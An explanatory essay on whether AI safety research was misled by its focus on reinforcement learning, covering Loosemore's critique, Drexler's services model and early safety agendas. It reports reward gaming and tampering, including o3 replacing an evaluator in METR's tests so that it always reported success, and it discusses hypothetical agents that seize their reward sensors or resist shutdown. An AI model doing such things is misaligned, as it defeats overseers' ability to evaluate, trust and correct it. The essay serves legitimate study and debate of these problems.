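# Was AI safety research misdirected by its reliance on reinforcement learning?

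## Reinforcement learning, reward gaming and the three questions in dispute

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems cause unintended harm and how to prevent it. Much of the field's early work described its problems in terms of reinforcement learning (RL), a training method in which a system acts, receives a numerical score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since the mid-2010s, critics such as Richard Loosemore have objected that nobody would ever build powerful AI this way, and that research on the dangers of such machines was therefore wasted. Defenders reply that RL was only an illustration, and that the problems researchers found in RL agents carry over to other AI designs. To follow the argument, readers need to know how RL works, where it is used in building present-day AI, and what researchers mean by "reward hacking", a common but loose phrase.

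### How reinforcement learning works

RL runs as a loop. The system in training, called the agent, receives an observation of its situation, such as the current screen of a video game, and picks an action, such as steering left. The action changes the situation, and a program returns a number called the reward. After many such steps, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that actions that led to high reward become more probable and the others less so. The loop then starts again. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights.

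The policy and the algorithm are easy to confuse. The algorithm uses the reward to change the weights, while the finished policy can run without receiving any reward. Researchers disagree about whether policies trained with RL also pursue reward as a goal. Alex Turner argues in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* that cheating by recent models does not prove that they do.

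The best-known case of RL going wrong comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark because it assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

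The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The agent still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

The training loop worked as designed. Hitting targets brought reward, so the algorithm made the steering that led to targets more probable, and circling the lagoon brought more reward than finishing the course. The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted, and the agent could score highly without doing what they wanted. *Specification gaming* (DeepMind, 2020) describes the points as a "shaping reward", meaning intermediate points that help an agent learn before it can complete the whole task. OpenAI's own account describes them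 simply as the game's scoring system. Under either description, DeepMind is right that going in circles was the optimal policy for that reward, and a better learning algorithm would have found it sooner.

Clark and Amodei proposed several remedies, including having people evaluate the agent's runs. They thought a very small amount of this feedback might have prevented the circling. Human feedback of this kind has since become common in training language models.

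### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Developers make one in stages, and most of the work comes before any RL.

Pretraining comes first. Developers train the network on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The text itself supplies the right answer at every step, so the network does not have to try out actions and wait for a score. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team trained the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data, then on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of carefully selected material with the same objective. Pretraining took most of the computation and gave the model most of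 its knowledge and its general command of language.

Developers apply RL afterwards, in a stage called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes two prominent kinds.

One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People look at pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The usual formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response a score *r* and sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The bigger the gap in scores, the surer the prediction. The reward model can then score millions of responses that no person ever reads, and its score serves as the reward.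 As Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set it out, the training algorithm looks for the policy π that maximises

average of *r*(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt and y the model's response. The second term measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference copy of the model, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there for a reason that the boat race makes plain. A reward model is a proxy, accurate for responses like those it trained on and unreliable for strange ones, and strong optimisation pushes a policy towards the strange ones.

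The other kind is RL with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check replaces the reward model. For example, the model writes a program and tests check it, or the model solves a maths problem and a checker compares its answer with a known one. For its largest model, the K2 Team used RL to train five versions, one each for search, office-type knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including knowing when to abstain). Each version acted in an environment such as a search engine, an isolated computer or a simulated user. A verifier scored the outcome, and the algorithm updated the model to favour successful behaviour. The team then merged the five versions into one and trained it further on demonstrations. RL took 4.7 of the 13.3 days of post-training.

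An automatic check is also a proxy, though it seems harder to fool than a model of human taste. Wang and colleagues point out that a program that checks only final answers gives the same reward to a valid proof, a lucky guess and a made-up argument that reaches the right answer.

Training recipes differ between developers. The K2 Team went straight from next-token prediction to RL with verifiers, whereas Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during RL, alongside more than 10 trillion tokens of text. OpenAI states in its documentation for GPT-5.5 that its reasoning models learn through RL to produce a long internal chain of thought before they answer. In each case RL builds on pretraining, so unlike the boat-race agent, which had no idea what a race was, a language model starts RL with a good deal of information about tests, graders and what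 programmers usually want.

### Gaming, tampering and reward-seeking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) did much to popularize the phrase "reward hacking". The paper appeared six months before the boat-race post and listed five research problems about accidents in machine learning. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) still cites it for the idea of an agent that obtains reward by an effective but unintended route. The paper illustrated the problem with an imaginary cleaning robot, which might close its eyes if rewarded for seeing no messes, or make messes if rewarded for each one it cleans up. More drastically, an agent might interfere with the physical device that computes its reward, such as the sensor that counts the score in a board game. Researchers call this "wireheading". The phrase "reward hacking" therefore covered more than one problem from the beginning, and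 it was never confined to RL. One of the paper's examples involves a genetic algorithm, which breeds variants of a design and keeps the ones that score best. It designed a circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead became a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer.

Reward gaming is scoring well by means the designers did not intend. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a clear case. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. The scoring program had already computed the correct answer for comparison, and o3's code searched the running program for that answer and returned it.

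Reward tampering is reward gaming in which the system alters the mechanism that produces the score. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) calls it an advanced form of specification gaming, another name for reward gaming. METR found that o3, given a task about programming-contest problems, replaced the function that evaluates solutions with one that always reported success, then submitted a trivial program and got a perfect score.

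Reward gaming can be hard to distinguish from tampering. In the graphics-chip case, o3 also disabled a step that the scorer needed to measure running time, which comes close to tampering. Commenters on Turner's post disagreed about a similar incident, in which a model overwrote a timer so that it returned zeros. One thought this looked like an attack on the reward itself, while another preferred to treat the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera.

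Reward-seeking concerns why a system acts as it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the program, model or person that scores its output) and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. Suppose the people who will use a model's code prefer ordinary loops, but training has left the model believing that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. If the model writes a comprehension because of that belief, it is reward-seeking, even if the code is correct and involves no cheating. The boat-race agent gamed its reward, but Højmark and colleagues do not count it as reward-seeking because it had no awareness of being scored.

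Reward-seeking is by far the hardest of the three to establish, because a model that pursues its developers' goals and one that pursues reward from its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Tampering with an evaluator is easier to establish because it leaves traces in the code.

Published work uses "reward hacking" for all of this. Wang and colleagues list reward gaming and reward tampering as synonyms or closely related terms, and Højmark and colleagues count reward hacking by a situationally aware model as a form of reward-seeking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, which also circulates as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*.

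Seeing a model cheat on a task does not show that a faulty reward in RL taught it to cheat. METR was testing o3, not training it, so cheating in those tests earned the model no reward. METR takes the cheating as evidence that o3 had learned to cheat during training, when cheating was rewarded. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that other explanations remain possible. Well-designed RL might have taught the model a general persistence that leads it to cheat, and training a model on documents about reward hacking can also induce it to cheat.

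### Three questions

Arguments over whether RL misdirected safety research tend to run three questions together.

Whether developers build powerful AI with RL depends on how much RL is meant. The examples above show that they use it, but Loosemore criticised designs in which a single reward signal controls all of an AI's behaviour, which may be called global RL. A model that learns mostly by predicting text and then goes through some RL is different, so evidence about one kind of system is not enough to draw conclusions about the other.

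Whether safety research depended on assuming reinforcement learning (RL) can vary from problem to problem, even within one paper. Amodei and colleagues wrote that some of their problems make sense only in the context of RL. They also wrote that they had concentrated on RL agents and supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers) for concreteness, and that similar issues were likely in other kinds of AI.

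One question is whether the results are useful if the assumption fails. An engineer could approach the boat race without RL by writing a program that generates a million boat controllers at random, lets each play the game, and keeps the one with the highest score. No controller would learn anything from reward. But if one happened to circle the lagoon, it would outscore every controller that finished the course, and the program would keep it. OpenAI's warning about the score therefore applies to this program too, although its experiment used an RL agent.

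A result can also lose its use even when the assumption holds. Amodei and colleagues suggested preventing an agent from understanding how its reward is generated, to make the reward difficult to hack. Developers do now train with RL, but they apply it to language models that, as Turner notes, already have the concept of reward from pretraining. Keeping such a model ignorant of how graders work would be much harder than doing the same with a robot that had never read anything.

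## The case that the research addresses systems nobody will build

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive psychologist who also worked on AI safety, argued in the LessWrong essay *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* (Loosemore, 2016) that the popular stories about dangerous AI share the bad assumption that RL will control the machine. He thought nobody could build an RL system as intelligent as a person, so donors who paid researchers to make such a system safe were wasting their money. The essay, which the archive at GreaterWrong (2016) dates to 31 October 2016, drew fifty comments, some of which led Loosemore to state his position more exactly.

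### The passage Loosemore attacked

His main example came from Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why the organisation would make AI risk a priority that year and gave non-technical readers one example of a problem for researchers to solve. He began with a DeepMind system that had learned to play Atari games by choosing controller inputs that maximised the score. A future system that acted outside video games and was much better at learning could get the most reward by altering its own reward "sensor" to always report the maximum, and by stopping anyone from shutting it down or undoing the change.

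This is a case of reward tampering. Karnofsky called it a formally correct solution to the RL problem, though probably not the behaviour anyone wanted. A system might need to be quite sophisticated and have a lot of real-world data to find this solution, so it could behave well in tests and go wrong after release. He wanted researchers to design a form of RL in which the system pursues a goal in the outside world that it can observe only indirectly.

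Loosemore objected to extrapolating from a system that plays Atari games to one that can outwit humanity. He accepted RL in small, local parts of a system, where the reward is clear and the courses of action are short and few. But he argued that when RL controls the whole system, a usable reward signal is almost impossible to find, and the possible courses of action are explosively numerous and may last for years. When a commenter said it would be surprising if no RL went on in humans, he agreed that some does but denied that this implies anything about the mind as a whole. He compared the mind to a computer, which does its basic operations in binary but can run programs that don't use binary numbers.

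### Rats, extra machinery and Winnie the Pooh

Loosemore bases part of his case on the history of psychology. Behaviourism, the dominant school from the 1930s, took its model from experiments in which a rat presses a lever, receives a food pellet, and presses the lever more often afterwards. Behaviourists proposed that the reward strengthens a direct link between a situation and an action, and that such links, with a few extensions, explain the behaviour of all thinking creatures. On this theory, the rat neither plans nor needs to understand what the lever does.

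As Loosemore tells it, psychologists had stopped believing this by about 1960, largely because most rewards arrive long after the behaviour that earns them. Someone might live on very little money through years of college and later get a good job. It is hard to see which of their thousands of actions the job should reinforce, or how a simple link could form across a decade. Reinforcement also doesn't easily explain how people solve new problems. A student in a library who applies L'Hôpital's rule, a technique from calculus, to an unfamiliar equation cannot have been rewarded for using it on that equation before. Nor did the student arrive at this step by trying actions at random, because a person can do too many different things in a library.

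Behaviourists responded by adding mechanisms to their theory. They suggested, for example, that people might keep records of what they did and sometimes scan them to strengthen a few links. Loosemore argues that these additions ended up providing all of the explanation, so cognitive psychologists studied them and stopped talking about reinforcement. He expected the same in AI. To make RL handle harder problems, researchers would have to surround it with cleverer components, until the reward was one number among thousands and hardly worth mentioning. He noted that even the Atari player was not pure RL.

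Kaj Sotala, one of the commenters, replied that RL no longer means what behaviourists meant by it. In the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, RL is a kind of problem, and any method that solves it counts as an RL method. Such a method need not try actions at random without understanding them. Another commenter described the simplest version as a program that predicts how much reward each action will lead to and takes the best one. The predictor can be as sophisticated as anyone can make it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, used machine learning to rule out most moves almost instantly and examined only a few candidates.

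Loosemore answered that the predictor was the extra machinery he had been talking about. He asked why a system in which thousands of components cooperate to understand a situation should make its final decision by maximising one number. He believed nobody had made such a system work, because the crude last step would throw away the intelligence of everything before it.

Sotala's reply defeats the argument from psychology. Rats and people do not learn by strengthening simple links, but that is little evidence about whether another method can solve the problem in Sutton and Barto's textbook. However, defining RL broadly as any method for getting reward also weakens the position of Loosemore's opponents, because a forecast that future AI will use RL then implies little about what that AI will be like. Warnings about "RL systems" in general therefore need further support.

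Loosemore was half right about the extra machinery. One commenter sketched a design in which large-scale unsupervised learning (learning from data without a teacher's answers or rewards) builds a rich set of concepts, and a quick and dirty RL algorithm uses them to choose actions. RL alone was weak, they wrote, but the combination could be very strong. Loosemore dismissed the idea as unproved, but it is a fair rough description of pretraining followed by RL. Most of the knowledge does come from the other machinery, as he predicted, but engineers kept the reward and found more uses for it even after that machinery became capable.

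Loosemore's remaining argument was that the computing resources RL needs grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task. He based this on a 2008 competition for RL programs, whose tasks included driving an underpowered car up a steep road, playing Tetris, keeping a simulated helicopter steady and keeping a football away from two opposing robots. He wrote that little had changed by the latest competition, and that hovering a helicopter takes about as much intelligence as an insect has.

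| Task to learn by RL | Computing power needed, according to Loosemore |
|---|---|
| Balancing a stick on its end | An Arduino, a small hobbyist circuit board |
| Controlling a model helicopter | A PC |
| Playing Go or Atari games | Google Brain, with tens of thousands of processor cores |
| Running an artificial rat that gets by in the real world | More than all the processing power on Earth |
| Cooking a meal | All the computing power in the local galactic cluster |
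| Being as smart as Winnie the Pooh | Every molecule in the universe, converted into a computer |

Only the first three rungs refer to things people had built. Loosemore gave no measurements or derivation for the rest. The last two are plainly jokes, but he meant the exponential growth seriously. A commenter objected that the basic loop of RL, predicting reward and then acting, does not require exponentially growing resources. Perhaps the learning methods of 2016 did, but nobody expected future AI to use them unchanged.

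A simple calculation shows where both of them have a point. Suppose a learner gets a reward only after twenty correct steps in a row, and has ten options at each step. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences, so a learner that tries them blindly will almost certainly never see a reward. But if the learner already picks the right option nine times out of ten, it will complete the sequence about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), which gives the training algorithm plenty of successes to reinforce. The combinatorial explosion is therefore a real problem for a learner that starts out knowing nothing, but a pretrained language model already knows a lot. Developers now use RL to train such models to write software and solve mathematics problems, which are much harder tasks than flying a helicopter.

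### Did safety researchers assume reinforcement learning?

Even if Loosemore was right about global RL, the research was wasted only if it depended on global RL. He wrote that when people in the field are asked about the main dangers, they describe a superintelligence controlled by RL "again and again and again". A commenter called gjm wanted evidence for this claim and went looking for it.

gjm pointed out that Karnofsky's post treats runaway RL systems as one thing to worry about, without assuming that any dangerous AI must be of that kind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, did not mention RL in its mission statement or in the summary of its technical agenda. A longer paper about the agenda mentioned RL as a possible part of an AI. gjm also looked up every reference to RL in the index of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's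 book, and found that none went further than suggesting RL might play a part in creating an AI. gjm searched LessWrong too and found some writers using RL agents in toy models, which gjm thought obviously harmless, but none of the posts gjm read predicted that RL alone would produce superintelligence.

This was one reader's search for a strong assumption, and a weaker reliance on RL is easy to find. In a MIRI research agenda, Taylor and colleagues (2016) ask how to train reinforcement learners to take actions that an intelligent overseer can assess more meaningfully. Karnofsky lists several problems about RL, such as designing systems that will not try to seize control of their rewards. His list also includes making machine learning easier to understand, coping with large changes in a system's inputs, and formally verifying that systems behave as specified. If RL had turned out to be a dead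 end, the problem about seizing rewards would have needed restating, but the work on changed inputs could have continued much as before.

Loosemore replied to gjm that almost every scenario assumes RL "when push comes to shove", and later added an explanation to the essay. His example was Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power and resources, since these help with almost any goal. Loosemore thought a programmer could fix this almost trivially by adding a top-level goal that limits how far the pursuit of means, such as power, can override the system's other goals. He wrote that whenever he suggested this to defenders of the scenarios, they changed the scenario so that the AI had developed through RL and no programmer could add the limit. He recalled that Daniel Dewey, an AI risk researcher, did this in a conversation at Stanford.

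One commenter remarked that Loosemore was answering replies that a few people had supposedly given to his objections, and that most people would reject those objections at the start, without any need for RL. Another doubted that the remedy was easy, because programmers cannot forbid "power" without defining it for the machine. In a chess program, for example, they would have to decide whether using the queen or capturing pieces was too powerful.

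People may well have fallen back on RL in conversation, as Loosemore describes, since it offers an explanation of how a machine could acquire goals that nobody wrote down. But remembered conversations are weak evidence about the direction of a research field, and gjm's search of published work counts for more.

### Does work on an unbuildable machine carry over?

Some commenters granted that future AI would not use RL but still thought the research worthwhile. One proposed thinking about any program that repeatedly takes in information and produces actions. If the program has preferences and acts on the world to fulfil them, it can fall into traps, largely regardless of how the programmers implemented the preferences. An RL agent can tamper with its reward. A program that maximises a utility function, a numerical measure of how good an outcome is, can write a bigger number into the memory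 location that stores utility. A program that decides by a vote among its parts can fill the electorate with new parts that favour creating more voters. On this view, safety research looks for mechanisms that avoid such traps, preferably ones that engineers can move from one design to another.

Loosemore agreed with that aim. He wrote that if people described the problem this way, "we are all pulling in the same direction", but he insisted that they did not. He argued that the difference mattered. If "RL" means a crude mechanism that maximises one number, a superintelligence of this kind might well rewire its own sensors, but nobody can build one. If "RL" loosely means a system that takes account of rewards in a flexible and subtle way, people could build it, but its many weak constraints and its model of itself as a whole would keep it from doing anything so foolish. A teenager might relabel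 the contents of one bedroom wastebasket as "the trash" to make a chore easier, but sensible people learn that tampering with definitions gets them nowhere. He told another commenter that tampering with a reward signal is like posting yourself a letter that announces a lottery win, then opening it and believing it.

Loosemore argues in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* that the machines in doomsday stories are logically incoherent, and that a real one would probably notice the incoherence in its design and modify itself to become more stable and safer.

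This argument is better than the one about computing power because it does not depend on a forecast about hardware. But I think it fails at the claim that an intelligent system would see tampering as foolish.

The teenager stops because getting caught means losing something they care about, such as their parents' trust. A system whose only goal is a high score has no such reason to stop, however well it understands what people meant. OpenAI's o3 is also a counterexample to the choice Loosemore offered, because it tampered with its scorer in METR's tests even though it is far from a crude mechanism that strengthens links between situations and actions.

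The commenter who had described the traps then gave what became the standard defence of this research, that its results will transfer. The commenter wrote that arguments about AI risk do not depend on a particular design, and that RL agents only illustrate them. Five years earlier, most of the arguments had been about utility maximisers, and progress on those was still useful for thinking about RL. If in another five years AI turned out to have some "architecture X", what researchers had learned from RL would probably carry over to it.

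Karnofsky once held a view close to Loosemore's. He gave significant weight to the argument that approaches to AI would change so much that technical work done at the time would probably be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because he came to see at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, within twenty years. The sooner it came, the more it would resemble existing systems. Conversations about open technical problems also persuaded him that plenty of work was worth doing whatever the timing. Even work that solved nothing directly might clarify what properties a safe system should have, or help build a community of researchers. Building a community does not depend on RL, but it would be a weak reason for choosing one research problem over another.

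Loosemore thought transfer was impossible in principle. He wrote that if a formalism does not scale, theories about how a future version of it will behave are pointless, and he called this one of the most obvious truisms of engineering and mathematics. A commenter replied that nobody can build a universal Turing machine or a Carnot engine either, but both are worth studying.

The examples are well chosen because the limits on these ideal machines also apply to real ones. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer with an unlimited memory tape. Alan Turing proved that no such machine can decide, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop. A Turing machine can compute anything a real computer can, so real computers have the same limit. A Carnot engine is an ideal heat engine that loses no energy to friction or stray heat. Its efficiency is 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*h and *T*c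 are the absolute temperatures of its hot and cold sides, and no real engine working between the same temperatures can do better. With a hot side at 500 kelvin and a cold side at 300, the maximum efficiency is 40 percent.

Loosemore replied by inventing the "Quring Machine". It sends its starting tape to a planet covered in primordial soup and waits for life to evolve, discover the tape, invent the equivalent of a Macintosh Plus and run the tape's program on it. If this doesn't happen, the machine tries another planet. The Quring Machine is also an abstract computer, but nobody would learn much by studying it. He argued that global RL was just as ridiculous because of the computation and waiting time it would need to gather enough experience.

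Studying a machine nobody can build can be useful, as Turing machines and Carnot engines show. The Quring Machine shows that abstraction alone does not make a machine worth studying. The commenter accepted both points and asked whether Loosemore still held that formalisms that do not work can teach us nothing. Loosemore repeated his distinction between global and local RL, which did not settle the question.

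Turing and Carnot had proofs connecting their ideal machines to real ones, which the Quring Machine lacks. Nobody in the thread offered a comparable proof for RL. The commenter suspected that such problems are inherent in all systems of motivation. If researchers found a change to a utility function that made a system corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, they could probably easily find a matching change to the way an RL system updates. That is a reasonable guess, but it would need to be checked for each result. Warnings like the one from the boat race may carry over more easily than remedies, which may depend on details of the training algorithm.

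### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler also doubted that the field was studying the right kind of machine, but he had a much higher opinion of RL. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, he objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind that rationally pursues its own goals. He proposed looking at how people develop AI systems and what the systems do, which is mostly to perform tasks such as translating a text or designing a part. As developers automate more tasks, including those of AI research itself, the world could acquire superintelligent abilities as a large collection of services, which Drexler called comprehensive AI services. These would include the service of developing new services, so the collection could keep improving without any one agent that improves itself.

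In this picture, RL is one way of producing services. Drexler argued that people who worry about RL tend to conflate the developers, the RL system that does the training, and the agent that comes out of it, which are separate in practice. The RL system uses rewards to adjust something else rather than seeking them itself, and it need not produce an agent. Even the idea of an agent earning its own reward becomes less clear, because modern systems often run many copies of an agent in parallel and pool their experience. A copy may take exploratory actions that lower its own reward but improve what the whole system learns. RL algorithms themselves improve because researchers keep the ones they like and discard the others, and the researchers' approval is different from the reward inside the program.

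Drexler also questioned whether capable systems would seek power. He cited the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery could serve even the narrow goal of playing the best possible chess. Bostrom had generalised the point to a wide range of goals. Drexler replied that this range excludes tasks with limited scope and duration. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, so accumulating resources for the long term would only waste effort. Such a system can use extensive knowledge of the world to translate better without doing anything else.

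Loosemore and Drexler therefore agree on little except that the field was considering the wrong kind of machine. Drexler did not conclude from this that safety research was worthless. He described an RL system with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to cause that fall. He wrote that keeping the developer, training system and agent distinct gives people places to exert control but does not prevent accidents or abuse. He also warned that, under his own model, AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build.

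The main objection to a world of services is that customers will want agents. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes this objection to "tool AIs", which only supply information or predictions and leave people to approve and carry out every action. It argues that such tools will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents that learn through RL and act for themselves. Not all of Drexler's services are tools in this sense, since he includes agents among the products that services can include. But the objection does count against his further claim that broad, general-purpose agents offer no compelling value over a collection of more specialised systems.

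Some researchers also want to build something closer to what Loosemore called a fantasy. In the chapter "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton (a co-author of the textbook Sotala cited) propose a new generation of agents. According to *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critical response, these agents would in many ways have more in common with MuZero, a game-playing RL system from 2019, than with language models. The critic agrees with Silver and Sutton on this but strongly disputes their confidence that they know, at least in outline, how to make such agents care about people. Although the agents are only a proposal, it is hard to maintain that nobody would try to build them.

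The AI agents that companies now sell partly fit Drexler's picture. Most are language models that can search the web, run programs and work through many steps, and people usually give them tasks with a definite end, such as fixing a software bug. The K2 Team's five specialised versions of its model look much like services, but the team merged them into one. Drexler had hoped that people could inspect and control a system at the boundaries between its specialised components, and a merged model has no such boundaries inside it. Developers can still impose outside limits on what it can access.

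AI systems still game rewards when their tasks are limited. o3 cheated on METR's graphics-chip task, which was as limited as translating a sentence. Drexler's argument gives a reason to expect that a system with a short task will not hoard resources or plan for its own survival, but no reason to expect that the task's score will match what the person who set it wanted.

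## What safety researchers have studied

The commenter gjm looked for writers who predicted that RL alone would produce superintelligence and found none. But research can depend on RL in less obvious ways. One way to check whether safety research did is to ask which problems in the main research programmes of 2014 to 2018 would disappear if nobody ever used RL.

### The programmes of 2014 to 2018

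MIRI released its technical agenda in December 2014 with a short announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The agenda, written by Soares and Fallenstein (2014) and later titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, has six topics. Four are about reasoning: how an agent should model a world that contains the agent, how it should choose between actions, how it should handle uncertainty about the result of a calculation, and how it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The other two are how to design agents that accept correction and how an agent could learn what people value.

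Little of this research involves RL. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem of choosing between actions with a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A program that uses standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and chooses betrayal, although the copy is certain to make the same move. The puzzle arises for any program that makes decisions, whether or not it was trained with rewards.

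The same is true of the shutdown problem, which is to give an agent preferences that make it shut down when somebody presses a button but give it no reason to cause or prevent the press. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, explain why this is hard. An agent that values shutdown less than carrying on will resist, and one that values it more will try to make people press the button. Making the agent indifferent doesn't help, because it then has reason to take large risks. Suppose shutdown and carrying on are both worth 10 points to it. A coin toss that gives it 20 or 0 is also worth 10 on average. But an agent that can force a shutdown whenever it loses gets 20 or 10, an average of 15.

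This argument assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. It applies however the agent got its utility function. According to Burden et al., safety researchers in the 2000s generally modelled AI this way, as did much of AI research at the time. Bostrom's well-known story of a machine that turns the Earth into a paperclip factory rests on the same assumption. Burden et al. question the assumption, since people have general intelligence without obviously maximising anything. Criticism of the early theory therefore applies better to utility maximisation than to RL.

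Soares and Fallenstein bring up RL mainly to criticise it. They discuss Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by how much reward it can obtain when the reward depends only on what the agent observes. They argue that high-scoring agents would probably seize control of their own observations instead of changing the world as the designers intended. Punishing such attempts would only encourage an agent to deceive its programmers until it was strong enough to succeed. Karnofsky later gave non-technical readers much the same warning. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that researchers need a way to state goals about the world itself, and that problem remains even if nobody builds an RL agent.

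In 2016 MIRI announced that it would spend about half its time on a second agenda, by Taylor and colleagues, for the case where advanced AI comes fairly soon and is built directly on the machine learning of the day. This agenda depended more on a particular technology than the 2014 agenda, which MIRI called "more agnostic" about how people would develop advanced AI. Even so, in the announcement MIRI described only one of the new agenda's eight problems in terms of RL. Others concern systems that sort things into categories, such as a cooking robot that should not conclude that the cat is food when it finds the fridge nearly empty.

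MIRI also matched the problems in its two agendas with those in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and warned that some of the matches were very rough.

| Concern | Soares and Fallenstein | Amodei and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving a goal in the world, not just a good reading on a sensor | Realistic world-models | Avoiding reward hacking | Generalizable environmental goals |
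| Limiting collateral damage | Domesticity | Avoiding negative side effects | Impact measures |
| Coping with unfamiliar cases | Ambiguity identification | Robustness to distributional shift | Inductive ambiguity identification |
| Supervising work that is hard to judge | – | Scalable oversight | Informed oversight |
| Learning by trial without disasters | – | Safe exploration | – |
| Trusting a more intelligent successor | Vingean reflection | – | – |

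Safe exploration has the closest tie to RL, since Amodei and colleagues define it in terms of the actions an RL agent tries while learning. They also describe an RL version of scalable oversight, in which an agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its steps. But they illustrate reward hacking with a program that places advertisements and shows popular ones in larger type. Larger type brings more clicks, so a brief burst of popularity can make an advertisement permanently dominant.

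Amodei and colleagues relied on RL more when arguing that the work was urgent. They expected three trends to make accidents more important: the growing promise of RL, more complex environments, and greater autonomy. If RL had stalled, they would have lost the first of these arguments and much of the reason to study safe exploration, but the other problems would mostly have needed new examples.

Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley used the mathematics of RL for a different purpose. In inverse RL, a program infers the reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. Russell and his colleagues extended this in 2016 to cooperative inverse RL, which Amodei and colleagues describe as an agent and a human working together to achieve the human's goals. The reward function here represents what the person wants, and the machine has to infer it. The machine receives no score from a sensor, so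 it has no incentive to tamper with one. The approach does make an assumption about people, namely that a reward function can describe what they want. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a postdoctoral researcher at the group's centre, lists inverse RL beside RLHF as a way of teaching objectives to models.

DeepMind's programme depended on RL the most. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training agents with a reward model and RL, as in RLHF. For harder tasks, they planned to have agents trained this way help the user judge the next agent's work. They acknowledged that the approach "relies heavily on the reinforcement learning framework" and said they chose this framework because it can express essentially every economically valuable task people do on a computer.

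However, Leike and colleagues defined their problem without reference to reward. They sought a policy that behaves as the user intends, and a reward function is only one way for users to communicate their intentions. Another is to demonstrate the task. Removing RL would have eliminated half of their proposed solution but not the problem itself. One of their two main assumptions, that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it, would still have been useful to other researchers.

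DeepMind also used RL as a test bed, which is a weaker form of dependence. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) posed eight safety problems as small RL tasks. They said they had left out interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), scalable oversight and reward learning only because these were harder to put on a grid. Researchers can use such tasks without believing that future AI will be an RL agent. But a convenient test bed can skew a field towards problems that fit it, and the omitted topics later became some of the largest in the field. The skew did not last long at DeepMind, where several of the same people proposed reward modelling a year later.

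### What reviewers counted

The papers researchers published may differ from the agendas they set out. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They searched two academic databases in November 2023 for work that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They then added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, and discarded any that lacked a clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow domain. They read each paper, assigned it keywords, and used these to sort the papers by risk and by method.

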